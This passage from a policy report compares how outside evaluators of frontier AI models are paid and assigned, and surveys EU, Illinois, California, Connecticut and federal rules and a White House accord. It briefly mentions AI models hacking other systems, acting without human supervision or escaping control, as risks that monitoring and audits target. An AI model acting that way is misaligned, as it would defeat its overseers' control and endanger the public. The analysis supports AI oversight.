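| Accrediting clearinghouse with an opt-in fee | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in | The clearinghouse, or a company that opts out | The least careful company may never join |
| Compulsory levy, with assignment by a third body | The third body | Every covered developer | The third body | Whoever controls that body can favour some evaluators |
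| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, or the developer if testing is voluntary | Ministers can change the institute's priorities or budget |

Under a direct contract, the developer can hire a different evaluator. A pooled fund would make that harder, though a large contributor could still complain to the fund's managers. A developer could leave an opt-in clearinghouse, but its departure would be visible. It couldn't opt out of a compulsory levy, so a levy is probably the best protection against a developer that wants to pick an evaluator likely to give a favorable result. A levy would also require a law and a body that companies and politicians can't easily capture.

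Public institutes don't depend on developers' fees, but governments can quickly change their priorities, as the US government did in 2025 when it turned CAISI's work towards national security. Smaller public institutes may also depend on larger ones for equipment. Adan and colleagues recommend that each institute in a joint test receive computing power and model access directly, not just through the lead institute.

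Rotation can be added to any of these arrangements. Koivula and Tlaie would replace an assessor after a set period, as the UK requires for listed companies' auditors, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests rotation to prevent overfamiliarity. Rotation helps less when few organisations can do the work. If only three could do a particular assessment and each served for two years, the first would return after four years away, probably with some of the same staff. Each incoming assessor would also spend its first weeks learning what its predecessor already knew.

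Neutral assignment does little about shared outlook either. In the example of the five evaluators, it lowered the developer's chance of a favourable report from 83% to 30% because their judgments were independent. If all five had learned the same methods from the same people and shared a blind spot, it would hardly matter which one the third body sent. To avoid this, the body would have to accredit people from other fields, such as medicine or industrial safety, and give them time to learn the work. Whoever sends them, evaluators can do little if the developer turns them away, unless a law or an earlier contract obliges it to let them in.

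## Laws and pledges that call for outside evaluation

In most places, a developer can legally turn outside evaluators away. The European Union expects outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with exceptions, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The United States also has voluntary state schemes, a bill in Congress and a pledge that six companies signed at the White House.

### The European Union

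The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers, usually the developers, of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has such risk. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models and to assess and reduce the systemic risks. It doesn't require them to bring in outside evaluators, but the Code of Practice of July 2025 does. Providers can sign and follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

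Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The code allows two exceptions. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation for a risk if the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip the evaluation if it started looking for a qualified evaluator early but couldn't appoint one, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

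Exempting companies that look for an outside evaluator and can't find one makes sense when there are so few evaluators, but whether a search succeeds depends on what the company offers. If a company offered only six weekdays of access, as SecureBio had with GPT-5.5, it might find no evaluator willing to take on a harder task, and officials would have to judge whether it had really tried.

Signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They also send the office their outside evaluators' reports, though the public may see only a summary. Breaking the code carries no penalty in itself, but a provider that breaks the Act can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model.

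In 2026 the European Commission's AI Office began working out how to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) limited the exercise to evaluators whom providers engage, excluding experts the Commission may appoint to test a model on its behalf. On 15 July, officials presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, explains that evaluators should know the field, be skilled at evaluation and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts mostly liked the proposal but suggested clarifying how to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office says its views may change.

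A lot will depend on how officials combine the scores. If they simply added them up, an evaluator with excellent virologists could make up for a financial tie to the provider. Setting a minimum score for each criterion would prevent that.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require third-party audits of AI models, though the audits are of companies. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, "large frontier developers" must each hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

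The auditor must be competent and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the main section of the law, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The law doesn't require the auditor to test a model. The framework has to describe how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. Suppose a developer promises to release a model only if its safeguards refuse at least 60% of high-risk biology requests. GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 66% in SecureBio's test, would qualify, and the auditor could truthfully report full compliance even though the best models refuse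 more than 90%.

An audit like this can still catch broken promises, because the auditor has to report material lapses. xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card might have been such a lapse. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do the job, which a week of testing a model can't establish.

The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

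Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Both can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, for example to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

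Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that only the Attorney General can sue, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Bad publicity is probably a stronger deterrent. A poor audit doesn't stop a company from releasing models, and it may come too late to affect a particular release. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra between spring and September 2026, so a yearly audit could have covered all three after their release.

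### Voluntary schemes in other states

California and New York have similar laws on frontier models but don't require audits. Large developers there only have to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, according to Latham & Watkins.

In September 2026, California passed two further laws that regulate evaluators. Under SB 813, an organisation can ask the state's Government Operations Agency to designate it as an independent verification organisation (IVO), a body that checks AI systems against set criteria. The organisation must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues report that would-be IVOs need the designation by 2028, but that no developer has to use one. The companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, which makes auditors easier to find but is not evidence of their competence.

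Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that is more relevant to the pharmacy chain. It sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems, including everyday applications, against risk standards that the state sets. Participation is voluntary, but a company whose system passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. If a customer sued the chain over a wrong dose, the chain could cite the assessment in its defence. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but also an incentive to choose the most lenient IVO.

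Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful, and an Ohio bill from December 2025 would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

### The federal proposals

Congress has not passed a law on outside evaluation. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the text for one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the FRONTIER Act as introduced and the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.

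The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make every company that has trained a frontier model publish reports on its models, whatever its revenue. It would require outside evaluation only of two groups, defined by their revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, would need a yearly audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, except that the frameworks would have to meet federal minimum requirements. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether they had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Kalkar and colleagues describe these assessments as twice-yearly, while the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*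 (2026) calls them ongoing.

The bill defines an acceptable level as one at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, if $B$ is the expected benefit and a catastrophe would cost $H$, the risk is acceptable as long as its probability $p$ satisfies

$$p<\frac{B}{H}$$

A model with expected benefits of $50 billion and a possible catastrophe costing $1 trillion would pass if the probability of that catastrophe were below 5%. If the benefits were only $5 billion, the limit would be 0.5%. The public would therefore have to accept more danger from more useful models. An IVO would also need estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it concluded that the risk was low but didn't quantify it, and it had no reason to estimate the models' economic value.

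The bill is stronger on incentives. The government could revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator that wanted to please its client would therefore risk losing its business. Evaluators might protect themselves by listing every conceivable problem, but that would probably burden developers less than lenient reports would harm the public.

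An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. No American law or pledge already in place lets an evaluator's finding lead so directly to stopping a model. Defying an emergency order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and other violations up to $1 million a day each.

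The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in this area, and its sponsors name the Illinois law as one of their targets. If it passed before 2028, the country's first mandatory audits might never take place under state law.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have:

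- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that they don't hack into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives all their reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

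The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord had no deadlines until December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

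Under these deadlines, each company will hire its auditor up to a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. The company may be tempted to ask the auditor to help write the standards, and the auditor would then be checking its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict and complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if the accord required accredited assessors. The complaint is still fair, because without a definition nobody can say whether the narrow assignments in OpenAI's pilot count as an audit of its controls.

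### The instruments side by side

A dash in the table means that the term is unknown.

| | Who is evaluated | By whom | How often | Against what | Who sees the result | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Signatories' models with systemic risk, with two exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators | For each model and risk | The signatory's criteria for acceptable risk | AI Office; perhaps a public summary | Under the Act, fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal |
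| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | An auditor the developer hires | Yearly from 2028 | The law's main section, including the developer's own framework | The public and state officials, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody has to be | Designated IVOs and registered auditors | No set interval | — | — | — |
| Connecticut pilot | Companies that volunteer | Up to five approved IVOs | — | Risk standards set by the state | — | — |
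| FRONTIER Act (bill), large developers | The developer | An auditor it hires | Yearly | Its own framework, subject to federal minimums | The public, with redactions, and officials | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), very large developers | The developer | A licensed IVO, as well as the auditor | Ongoing or twice a year | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Federal officials, and states that opt in | As above; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
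| White House accord | The six signatories | An auditor each one hires | Not set | Whether its own controls work | The board committee | No legal penalty |

In most of these arrangements the developer chooses the evaluator, and in several it also writes the standard. Under a licence like the one in the FRONTIER Act, developers would still choose, but from fewer evaluators.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday ones

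Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers have focused on catastrophes and neglected more common harms. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control. If the pharmacy's chatbot recommended a dangerous dose to 200 parents over a year, that wouldn't count, because the cases would be separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't on the list.

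Kalkar and colleagues worry that evaluators will become very good at answering developers' questions but be of little help to a hospital or employer choosing a product. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act sets the same condition for emergency orders, though this doesn't prove that Anthropic influenced it. Kalkar's team also has an interest, since its members belong to organisations such as Humane Intelligence that work on evaluating AI in use and could gain from a wider mandate.

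There are good reasons for special laws on catastrophes. A pharmacy can correct its chatbot after the first complaint, and a harmed customer can sue, but nobody can undo the release of a virus. Only a few companies train models that might help cause a catastrophe, so the law can cover them without burdening thousands of others.

The FRONTIER Act also allows the everyday rules that Kalkar and colleagues want. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, states could still regulate how companies deploy and use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. Illinois could, for example, require a pharmacy to have its chatbot tested on children's doses. The EU's Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but once these apply, companies will mostly be able to assess those systems themselves.

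A state that is allowed to regulate may still not do so, and one that tested only the pharmacy might not get far. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's auditors tried to examine an algorithm at the state's unemployment agency. The agency depended on an outside developer for the data and couldn't give the auditors credible, complete and timely figures. An evaluator of the pharmacy's chatbot could have the same trouble if the underlying model caused a wrong dose. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want developers to be required to share information with evaluators of products built on their models. That would do more for everyday safety than stretching the definition of a catastrophe. The EU already has a similar rule, which requires model providers to give certain information to companies that build on their models.

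### Whether there are enough evaluators

Another objection is that governments are requiring audits before there are people to do them or standards to apply. Latham & Watkins expects developers covered by the Illinois law to have few auditors to choose from at first. Financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The firm advises developers to start looking now. It sells legal advice to such companies, but the shortage is real. All six signatories of the accord had to find an auditor by the end of the same month.

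Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for company accounts, but there are hardly any for the safety of AI models. Kalkar and colleagues note that many of the American bills acknowledge this gap and borrow from existing guidance. They also fear that a mandate without well-designed institutions behind it would leave oversight open to capture by the industry.

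The usual reply is that firms won't train auditors until they expect work for them, and that the Illinois law gives them until 2028. Few auditors would be needed, too. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about half a person-year. If ten developers each needed an annual audit four times that size, the audits would take 20 person-years annually. An accounting firm could supply some of those people and contract with safety specialists for the rest, which the Illinois law allows.

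How convincing this is depends on what the auditor has to judge. Checking whether a company ran the tests it promised is close to ordinary audit work, so Illinois can probably find enough people to do it. Deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk requires science that doesn't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for such assessments, and hiring more people would not produce that science in time.

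A weak audit can be worse than none if customers take it as proof of safety. The EU's code deals with this by letting a company go without an evaluator when it can't find a qualified one, as long as it accounts for the added uncertainty. Kalkar and colleagues would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't pass by withholding records. They suggest testing evaluators' skills independently, as forensic laboratories do with their staff.

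Congress could also separate the two duties in the FRONTIER Act. Compliance audits would start on schedule, but verdicts on acceptable risk would wait until IVOs usually agree when they see the same evidence.
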